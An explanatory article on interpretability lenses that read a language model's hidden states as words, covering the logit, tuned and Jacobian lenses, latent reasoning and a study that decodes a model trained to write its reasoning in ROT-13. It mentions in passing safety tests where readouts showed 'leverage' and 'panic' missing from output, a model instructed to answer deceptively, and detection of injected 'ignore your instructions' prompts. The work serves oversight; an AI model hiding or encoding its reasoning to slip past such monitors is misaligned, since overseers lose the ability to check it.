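# Training language models so that their internal reasoning stays readable as words

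## What does it mean to read a model's internal state as words?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It computes each prediction through arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Some of these vectors can be translated into words that describe what the model is working out, but many others have no known translation. Researchers have therefore begun to change how they train models, hoping to keep more of this internal arithmetic translatable, and have had to measure how much ability the models lose as a result.

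People who oversee AI systems want to read a model's internal state because its final answer can leave out what produced it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes safety tests in which a readout of a model's vectors included words such as "leverage" and "panic" even where the written output did not make them explicit.

### From text to vectors and back

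The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a single character or a fragment such as "ing", and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the whole computation as pseudocode. The model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a vector stored as a column of a matrix. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*.

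The vector then passes through a stack of layers, of which a model may have anywhere from 12 to 96 or more, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. After "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", for instance, the vector at "it" has to draw on both the chicken and the road, since the sentence could go on "was too tired" or "was too wide". The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is

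h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) is what attention adds in layer ℓ, and f(ℓ) is what the feed-forward part adds. The running total h(ℓ), for one token position after a given layer, is the *hidden state*, which much of the literature calls the residual stream.

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard size. The classic recipe subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation; Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Then comes the *unembedding*, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies its vector with the hidden state entry by entry and adds up the results. *Softmax*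 turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The experiments repeatedly use several measures of these probabilities. Cross-entropy, the loss that ordinary training reduces, is the average of −ln p over the tokens that really came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to that average, so a perplexity of 4 is as good as an even guess among four tokens. *KL divergence* compares two distributions P and Q by summing P × ln(P/Q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when they are identical. Its value can change when P and Q are swapped, so it is not a true distance, a correction that a commenter made to *interpreting GPT*.

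### A projection small enough to do by hand

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens and a hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1). This example leaves out the normalisation.

| Token | Token vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 24.4% |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 9.0% |
| run | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 66.2% |
| the | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.4% |

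The model gives "run" the highest score. The state can be recovered from the four scores, because the score for "cat" is its first number and the score for "dog" is its second. It can also be recovered from the probabilities: to within rounding, ln(66.2/9.0) is 2, the first number, and ln(66.2/24.4) is 1, the second. The top word alone is not enough to recover the state. "Run" scores highest whenever both numbers are positive, so (1, 2), (0.1, 7) and every other state in that quarter of the plane give the same word as (2, 1).

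The same arithmetic gives four scores and a winning word if we replace the final state (2, 1) with a state from the middle of the network, or even with two random numbers. Applying the unembedding to a vector in this way is called *vocabulary projection*. The logit lens uses it to read an ordinary model layer by layer. More generally, a *lens* is any procedure, fixed or learned, that maps a hidden state to scores over the vocabulary. Every vector of the right length has a projection, so the test of whether a state is readable is whether a person can tell from the few top words what the model goes on to use.

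A model's intermediate vectors need not be readable as words. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs exactly the computation of GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. The rotation preserves all the information, but the projection no longer gives sensible words. In the toy case, a quarter turn takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and the top word changes from "run" to "dog", even though a later layer could turn the vector back.

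Real models have the toy's imbalance on a larger scale. With 50,257 scores and 1,600 numbers, there are far more equations than unknowns, so the complete list of scores will normally determine the state, apart from what the normalisation has removed. But a person reads only the top five or ten words, so those words have to convey the meaning.

### Where the unwritten reasoning happens

A model could complete the prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" by first identifying the country as France, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If it does, this step happens across its layers, at a single token position, before it outputs anything. There is good evidence that models take such intermediate steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments that recovered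 an intermediate item of this kind from the hidden states of models answering two-step questions. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that the hidden states of reasoning models carry information about whether an answer will be correct before the answer is written, though it acknowledges that no single layer stands out as the place where the reasoning happens.

The number of layers limits how much a model can do this way. A model can get past this limit by writing a *chain of thought*, which is its reasoning set out as text before the answer. Each written token is fed back in as input, and the whole stack of layers runs again. Writing steps out also seems easier to learn. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) found that relatively shallow models could learn to do it from limited data, while spreading the steps over the layers took deeper models and more training.

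The other place for unwritten reasoning lies between positions, when a model runs through the stack again but writes no token. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TYLER*, state the general loop compactly. Let x(t) be the sequence of vectors that the model has received so far. Then

written step: x(t+1) = [x(t); emb(a(t))]

latent step: x(t+1) = [x(t); z(t)]

In a written step, the model picks a token a(t), looks up its embedding and appends it. In a latent step, it appends one or more vectors z(t) directly, and the user sees nothing. A vector that replaces a written token as a step of reasoning is called a *latent thought*. Methods differ in how they compute it. In Coconut, built by Hao and colleagues, z(t) is the final hidden state after normalisation, so the model skips the unembedding, the choice of a token and the embedding lookup. After a set number of latent thoughts, a marker token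 returns the model to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues did not intend these thoughts to map back to language, but they note that one can still apply the unembedding and softmax to them, as one can to any vector of the same size.

If the toy model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, a written step from the state (2, 1) picks "run" and feeds back (1, 1). A written step from (1, 2) would feed back the same vector, so the difference between the two states is lost. A latent step keeps the difference because it feeds back (2, 1) itself. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token can carry roughly 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers can carry 40,960. These are capacities, and a latent thought may carry far less. Attention also links written steps, since later positions read the hidden states of earlier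 ones at each layer. But in written reasoning, information from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a word, which a person can read.

(The literature often calls these two directions vertical and horizontal, with little agreement on the details. Horizontal reasoning in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* means writing tokens; in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) the horizontal axis is a latent state that persists from one position to the next.)

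### Decodable, used, complete

When a readout of a hidden state yields a sensible word, one could make three different claims about it, and people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

Content is *decodable* if a simple reader trained for the purpose can recover it from the state. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states with known labels and then test on new states. A projection can produce words even when the content of interest isn't decodable. If a prompt in the past tense and a prompt in the present tense both leave the toy model in the state (2, 1), the projection is "run" both times, and no probe can recover the tense.

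The opposite case, where the content is present but the top word doesn't show it, is more common in practice and easier to misread. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials in which a model had answered wrongly, and the probe found the right answer 74% of the time, where chance was about 2%. The paper takes this as evidence that the right answer was present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to a related inference, that the model must have lost the information between its hidden state and its output scores. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2. Option 0 always wins, so the model is wrong half the time. Yet option 1 scores −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so its score fully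 determines the answer. A probe of either the hidden state or the scores would be right on every error.

They also ran the comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B, with prompts that assigned a task to each of six names and then asked for one of the tasks. On the 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder that read the final hidden state was right 14% of the time, and one that read only the scores of the 25 candidate tasks was right 18% of the time. This result doesn't support the idea that the scores had lost information the state contained, but the test was small, with 20 training examples for each task, and could have missed a modest difference.

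Content is *used* if altering it inside the model changes what the model goes on to do. If everything later in the toy model depends only on the first number of the state, the second number is still perfectly decodable, but changing it from 1 to 6 has no effect. Researchers therefore have to alter decodable content to find out whether the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the prompt instructed the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many features of which few are active at once. They ranked these features once by how much weight the probe gives them and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The tops of the two rankings shared only about 12% of their features.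 Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped it on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%.

The contrast is real but smaller than in the headline numbers. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the figures were 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for those that mattered only to the probe. So much of what a good probe reads has some effect on behaviour, but not in proportion to its weight in the probe. A model can also use content that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer states changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.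 Near the output, probes could read the count from states that no longer affected it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model is not using something.

A readout is *complete* if it leaves out nothing in the state that affects the model's behaviour, which is a much harder condition to meet. If the toy state has a third number, making it (2, 1, 5), and every token vector has a zero in third place, the scores are still 2, 1, 3 and −2. If a later layer reads all three numbers, what the scores reveal is decodable and used, but the layer also uses the 5, which affects none of the scores. A full-sized model will seldom have exactly this kind of blind spot, because it has more token vectors than dimensions and they can cover every dimension. But keeping only the top-scoring words makes the readout incomplete again.

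In the models that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines, most features lie outside the part of the state that a few words can describe. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses a case from that work in which a model processes Spanish text. The model seems to carry the fact that the text is Spanish along at least two pathways. One makes the fact available for explicit report and flexible reasoning, and the other supports automatic handling of the language. The researchers' intervention disrupted only the first pathway. If an overseer made the same edit and then questioned the model, its report would change, but it would still handle the text as Spanish.

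## When do the hidden layers of an ordinary model decode into words?

The training loss of an ordinary language model depends only on the model's final output, so it doesn't require the middle layers to use the coordinates of the vocabulary. The rotated GPT-2 described above shows that they could use any others. Even so, the middle layers of many models decode into sensible words. How reliably they do so depends on the depth of the layer, the model, what the hidden state contains and the decoding method. Researchers use three main methods.

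### The logit lens: skip the remaining layers

Since every layer only adds to the hidden state, the final state is the state after layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, leaves out the second part. With U for the unembedding and norm for the model's final normalisation, it is

logit lens: softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ)))

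The post applied this to the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense and sometimes a shallow guess, such as a word of the right part of speech, which later layers improve. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess is "oreceptor", which later layers replace with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess is "million", but the actual text continues with "billion". By the middle of the network, GPT-2's final top guess is usually near the top of the list. The token just read drops out of the top words almost at once, though it often stays within the top few thousand of the 50,257 tokens.

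In one example, the prompt uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats it up to the last word. GPT-2 predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low in the readout until the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy the word, in a form or at a position where the readout did not show it.

nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect the projection to work. First, a layer that computes x + f(x) leaves the coordinates alone unless training favors changing them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which penalizes many small changes less than one large change. Both are tendencies and don't guarantee that the projection will work on a particular model.

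### Why the logit lens fails on other models

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the method extracts little from GPT-Neo, another family of open models, and tried to fix this by running the last layer before projecting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the fix only partly works, and that on GPT-Neo-2.7B the readout makes no sense before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half of the layers is often just the input token. This failure is misleading because a person could mistake relevant words from the prompt for the model's reasoning. All these models have the additive layers that were supposed to keep the coordinates fixed, so additive layers alone are not enough to make the method work.

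Belrose and colleagues also measured a bias that cannot be seen in a single readout. They averaged each token's probability over a large amount of text, for both the lens and the model's real output, and compared the two averages by KL divergence. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap is around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of their proper probability, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias is large enough that one can predict the direction in which its readouts will change, so they are a poor record of a model changing its guess as evidence comes in.

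The paper traces the trouble to three properties of hidden states. The simplest is that the later layers may add a nonzero vector on average, whatever the text. In the toy model with four tokens, suppose they always add (0, −3). The state (2, 1) then ends as (2, −2), for which "cat" has the highest score, but the logit lens still gives "run".

Hidden states also tend to have a few outlier dimensions, whose values vary far more than the rest. These dimensions are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them, and they dominate the statistics of every later comparison. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by its size, so a few huge entries also shrink all the others.

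Even after the outliers are removed, the hidden states' representation changes from layer to layer, which is called *representational drift*. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which describe how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The matrices grow less alike the more layers lie between them, and the final layer often differs sharply even from its neighbours. The unembedding fits the final layer, so it may decode states from earlier layers incorrectly.

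### The tuned lens: learn a translation for each layer

Belrose and colleagues correct for all this with a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector b(ℓ) for each layer, which together they call a translator:

tuned lens: softmax(U · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

In the toy model, b = (0, −3) cancels the constant shift, and the readout becomes "cat". In the model with a quarter turn, a matrix A that reverses the turn maps (−1, 2) back to (2, 1), and the readout is "run" again.

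The language model stays frozen. Each translator starts as the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, and training adjusts it to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. Because the target is the model's own output and not the true next word, learning facts that the model lacks would not reduce a translator's loss.

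The tuned lens has lower perplexity and much smaller bias than the logit lens on every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gives interpretable predictions well before layer 21. A translator fitted to one layer also works on nearby layers, and the penalty for moving it grows as the layers' covariance matrices become less similar (the rank correlation is −0.78). This supports drift as the explanation. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with a penalty of at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

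A learned map could do well by picking up patterns that the model never uses, so Belrose and colleagues devised a test, *causal basis extraction*, to check for this.

1. Find the direction in the hidden state whose erasure most changes the lens's output. To erase a direction means to set the state's component along it to its average value, and the KL divergence between the outputs before and after measures the change.
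2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to the ones already found, and repeat.
3. Erase each of these directions in the model itself, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the model's final output moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model, but directions with almost no influence on the lens still had at least a slight influence on the model. In a companion test on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten strongest directions with values from another text and checked whether the lens's output and the model's output changed in the same way. Agreement rose towards the later layers and was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

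The tuned lens reads content that the model uses. But the test concerns directions that matter for the final prediction, and it doesn't establish that the top word gives a direction's meaning at that layer. The later dispute starts from this gap.

The same paper also shows that a hidden state can be useful without being decoded into words. Some prompts told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer, and the researchers tried to detect these attacks from how the tuned lens's predictions changed across layers. The method's AUROC, the chance that a random attacked prompt looks more anomalous than a random normal one, was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks. A measure that used no vocabulary, only how unusual the middle hidden state was, did about as well on those five. Of the other four tasks, it did worse than the tuned lens on one and better on two.

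### The Jacobian lens: average where a small change leads

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), is the original publication of the third method. It asks how a small change to a middle state would move the final state. The answer for one text is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each number of the final state per unit of change in each number of the middle one. The Jacobian lens averages these matrices over many texts:

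J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens: softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

If J(ℓ) is the identity, this is the logit lens. The average includes later positions t′, so a word can score highly because the state makes the model more likely to write it later in the text.

To see the effect of averaging, suppose the rest of the four-token model leaves the first number of the state alone and adds c times that number to the second, where c is 2 in half of all texts and 0 in the other half. The averaged matrix uses c = 1, so it turns the state (2, −1) into (2, 1), for which "run" scores highest. In a text where c is 0, however, the state stays at (2, −1) and the model outputs "cat", which is also the logit lens's readout. The Jacobian lens gives the word that the state pushes the model towards on average across texts, even when the model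 outputs a different word in the current text. *Silent Alarm* (2026) therefore warns against treating the readout as a prediction of the next token, and describes it as content that the model could put into words.

By default, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, though ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, they measure the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. A derivative describes only small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole state, so only experiments can show whether the result is worth reading. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that doubling every state at some layer and compensating elsewhere would leave the network computing the same function. This would change the size of J(ℓ) but not the readout, because the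 normalisation removes the factor. The objection therefore applies to claims about the size of the matrix but not to claims about a word's rank.

Each token has its own direction at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a token's score, which is the product of its direction and the hidden state, divided by a factor that is the same for all tokens. Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to edit a hidden state by measuring how much of each of two tokens' directions it contains, swapping the two amounts, and leaving the rest unchanged.

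For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, such exchanges put the answer matching the replacement first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals takes effect about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the numbers, whereas both should work at the same depth if the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8".

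On Opus 4.5, the lens shows several steps of a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in order. The number 21 reaches the top of the readout around 71% of the way through the network, 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 arrives only in the final layers. The lens can also pick up content unrelated to the text at hand. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the readout in the middle of the word "crookedly".

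These tests still rely on directions that the lens supplied. So Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They then split each representation into the part that 25 token directions can reconstruct and the remainder. The reconstructed part, which is readable as words, holds only about 10–15% of the variance, yet exchanging it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 two-step questions. Exchanging the much larger remainder redirected the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the token directions from changing in later layers.

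Gurnee and colleagues place the readable content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Before that range, the readout is close to noise. Within it, a few tokens stand out clearly, and the same word tends to stay on top from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the model's prediction of the next token. They sampled 25 layers, so these boundaries are accurate to about four percentage points.

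All of those signs come from the lens, and a blank early layer might only mean that the lens fails there. To measure the lower boundary in another way, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and followed the state through the network. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. This shows a change at that depth, but they acknowledge that earlier layers might still contain words in a form that the lens can't read.

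### The answer, or the step before it?

Belrose and colleagues view each layer as refining a prediction of the next token, so they judge a lens by whether its readout matches the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues want a lens to show the concepts the model uses along the way. These aims conflict whenever the model takes an intermediate step that it doesn't write out.

For the prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a middle layer might contain "France" while the final output is "Paris". A tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so training penalises any probability it gives to "France" and rewards it for using whatever in the state lets a matrix produce "Paris" directly. A tuned lens with zero loss would give the final distribution at every layer and never show an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues call this tendency "skipping ahead".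 It follows from the objective, so more data or better fitting would make it worse.

Three lenses give different results on a question whose steps go through "color" and "Mars" to the answer "red". The Jacobian lens ranks all three words at the top, in that order. The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, with the intermediate words only at lower ranks. The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah".

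A larger comparison used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the expected output. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of them on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the other lenses' directions.

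The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's output, the task for which Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens. The tuned lens does this best at every depth, and through most of the network the Jacobian lens does worse than even the uncorrected logit lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, however, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from the constant b(ℓ), which is the same for every input.

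The evidence favours the Jacobian lens for reading intermediate steps, though its inventors chose the tests and used only intermediates that are single tokens. Their template lens averages the model's states just before a given word, over many passages that lead up to it, and then looks for that pattern elsewhere. It also sometimes skips ahead, yet it finds single-token intermediates about as often as the Jacobian lens, which suggests that learning from data isn't the whole problem. The tuned lens is still better for finding the depth at which the output is settled. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn to skip ahead, which may be why Gurnee and colleagues still find it useful in practice.

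### Lenses on every component of a 70B model

All the readouts so far come from the hidden state between layers. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) also applies the tuned lens to the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward components. Its system, OmniLens, uses 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, with six in each of the 80 layers and two more at the ends.

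With full matrices, such a set would need about 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model. OmniLens instead writes each matrix as the identity plus a rank-64 correction, the product of two thin matrices, which reduces the total to 509 million. To save memory during training, it computes the KL terms exactly only for the most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a weighted sample.

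To check what the simplified matrices lose, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared them with full ones on GPT-2 Small. The two lenses agreed on the top word at 88.8% of positions at the final layer, but at only 56.7% at layer 0. A version of the simplified lens with as many parameters as the full matrices matched the model's output about as well as they did, with an average KL divergence of 0.539 against 0.543. It still chose a different top word at about a fifth of positions, averaged over the layers, so the decoded word depends partly on the lens even when two lenses are about equally accurate. They could not repeat the comparison at 70 billion parameters because training a full set would have taken too many resources.

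Dense coverage also let them test whether a behaviour is best changed where it shows up in words. On LLaMA-3-8B, they counted the toxic words in each component's readout, then subtracted a toxicity direction from that component and measured how toxic the model's text became. Editing the feed-forward outputs reduced toxicity the most, even though their readouts had the fewest toxic words. Editing the feed-forward inputs, whose readouts had many toxic words, made the text more toxic.

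Across the six component types, the rank correlation between visibility and effect was −0.43, but a correlation of this size easily arises by chance with so few items. The most effective component also differed between LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-2. So the study shows that visibility and effect can diverge, but not that they usually do.

Another of its experiments, however, suggests that a lens can sometimes be a reasonable guide to where an edit will work. The experiment helped models answer two-step questions by adding a stronger representation of the intermediate fact to the hidden state, at a layer chosen using the lenses. Edits at that layer achieved 61% of the largest possible gain on the 8B model and 82% on the 70B model, compared with 34% and 66% for the final layer.

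### English inside encoded reasoning

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states could still be read if its written reasoning became unreadable. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The final answers stayed in English. For training data, they used the original model's own responses to about 85,500 prompts, with the reasoning converted into the cipher.

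The researchers then asked the model 50 questions, such as what the capital is of the state where the first American woman in space was born, and it got 72% right. While the model wrote its encoded reasoning, they applied the plain logit lens to its hidden states. In the intermediate and late layers, the top token was often the English word that the model was about to finish writing in cipher. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. With low-scoring tokens left out, part of that layer's readout was "need find out where Roosevelt was born many was born New York City".

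Fang and Marks turned this into a decoding procedure that needs no knowledge of the cipher. It takes the top token at each position, drops repeats and has a small language model rewrite the result as a legible paragraph. A larger model then scores the paragraph against the true reasoning. Text from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40, and keeping only high-scoring tokens improved it considerably. Averaging over neighbouring layers added little.

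The study also used probes. The researchers recorded the model's state for a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English and looked for similar states during the encoded reasoning. This worked best around layer 20, so the concept was detectable at a quarter of the model's depth, while the lens's projection through the unembedding still gave mostly noise at half its depth.

The result may not extend to every kind of unreadable reasoning. Fang and Marks changed the model with a small, low-rank update and left its embedding and unembedding alone, so the easiest solution for training to find may have been to keep reasoning in English and add a cipher at the end. They note that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might be more complex, might not map onto English word by word, and might use states less aligned with English. They also read the states without editing them, so the experiment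 doesn't establish that the English words caused the encoded ones.

### Which layers, which models, which content

The depth at which projection starts to work depends on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on Sonnet 4.5:

| Depth | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Noise | Prediction mostly from a constant |
| 38–58% | Few intermediate steps | Intermediate steps begin to appear | Mostly the eventual output |
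| 62–92% | Many intermediate steps | Intermediate steps | Mostly the eventual output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

The cipher study fits this pattern on a different model. Layer 40 of 80, where the logit lens gave little, is at 50%, and layer 58 is at about 72%. Other researchers have begun to treat the range as a rule of thumb. *U-Space* (2026) reads its three models at two-thirds of their depth, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes over the 38–92% band for a model on which it fitted 63 lens layers. The last layers are the easiest to project, but in an ordinary model they mostly contain the next word. (Whether the same holds for latent thoughts, many of which are final states too, is a separate matter.)

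The choice of model matters most for the plain logit lens, which is informative on GPT-2 and the 70B reasoning model but close to useless on much of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. A fitted lens removes most of that difference in predicting the output. There is less evidence on how the choice of model affects reading intermediate steps. The main results come from large production models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich readable part. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the Jacobian lens did not replicate on GPT-2. The test used a port of the code to a CPU, which could have caused the failure, but the same result would also be expected if the method needed a larger model. None of these models had been trained to make their middle layers readable, and such training changes the results considerably.

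Even at the right depth in a suitable model, some kinds of content decode into words much better than others, and concepts with one-token names do best. When Gurnee and colleagues tested intermediate concepts with names of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens found them less often as the names got longer. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". The template lens had roughly the same success rate at all four lengths, but someone has to list its words in advance.

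Countries decode into words better than small numbers do. The researchers tested sixteen types of question by replacing one concept with another of the same kind. For example, they replaced France with China before asking about the capital, the language or the continent. The model's top answer matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked most reliably for countries, which were strongly present in the readout beforehand, and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in another part of its state, or it may use directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

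The readout also shows only a limited amount at once. At a typical position, about 25 token directions are active beyond chance, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the state. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at any time, across all the readable layers combined. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The readout was then better evidence of the topic than of the list's contents.

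Content is hardest to find when the model uses it without having to report it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of a fixed width and had it continue the text. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and an edit that would have replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked how long the line was, number words appeared at twenty positions, the model answered 46, and the same edit changed the answer to 65. The lack of numbers in the first readout therefore did not show that the model wasn't keeping count.

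## Do latent thoughts decode into words when no loss asks for it?

A latent thought in Coconut is a last-layer state, the kind of state that is easiest to project onto the vocabulary in an ordinary model. But no word follows it and the training loss skips its position, so nothing rewards it for giving any word a high score. Even so, when small models learn arithmetic this way, the top tokens of their latent thoughts are often the intermediate results a person would write down. Most of the evidence comes from Coconut and a later method, CODI, both of which train models on written solutions.

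### How Coconut replaces written steps

In one problem from GSM8k, a collection of grade-school maths questions, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku. The task is to find how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

Hao and colleagues start with ordinary training on such solutions and then remove the steps one at a time, from the front. For arithmetic they put two latent thoughts in place of each removed step, so this problem would pass through four stages:

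| Stage | Latent thoughts | Text the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 2 | 4 | 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 3 | 6 | answer 70 |

A last stage keeps the six thoughts and drops whatever text is left over from longer solutions. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage k as

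L(k) = average of −log p(s(k+1), …, s(M) | h(k), x)

where x is the question, s(1) to s(M) are the written steps, and h(k) is the latent state that stands in for the first k of them. In practice the remaining text includes the answer as well. Each thought is a differentiable function of what came before it, so training can adjust the thoughts to make the later text more likely.

Hao and colleagues stress that this loss trains a latent thought to help predict what follows, not to compress the step it replaced. But in stage 1 the model still has to write "30 + 40 = 70", and the text no longer contains the step that produced the 30. The model can work out the 30 in its latent thoughts or calculate it from the question when it writes the equation. The loss does not reward one method over the other, and it does not specify how a vector should represent 30.

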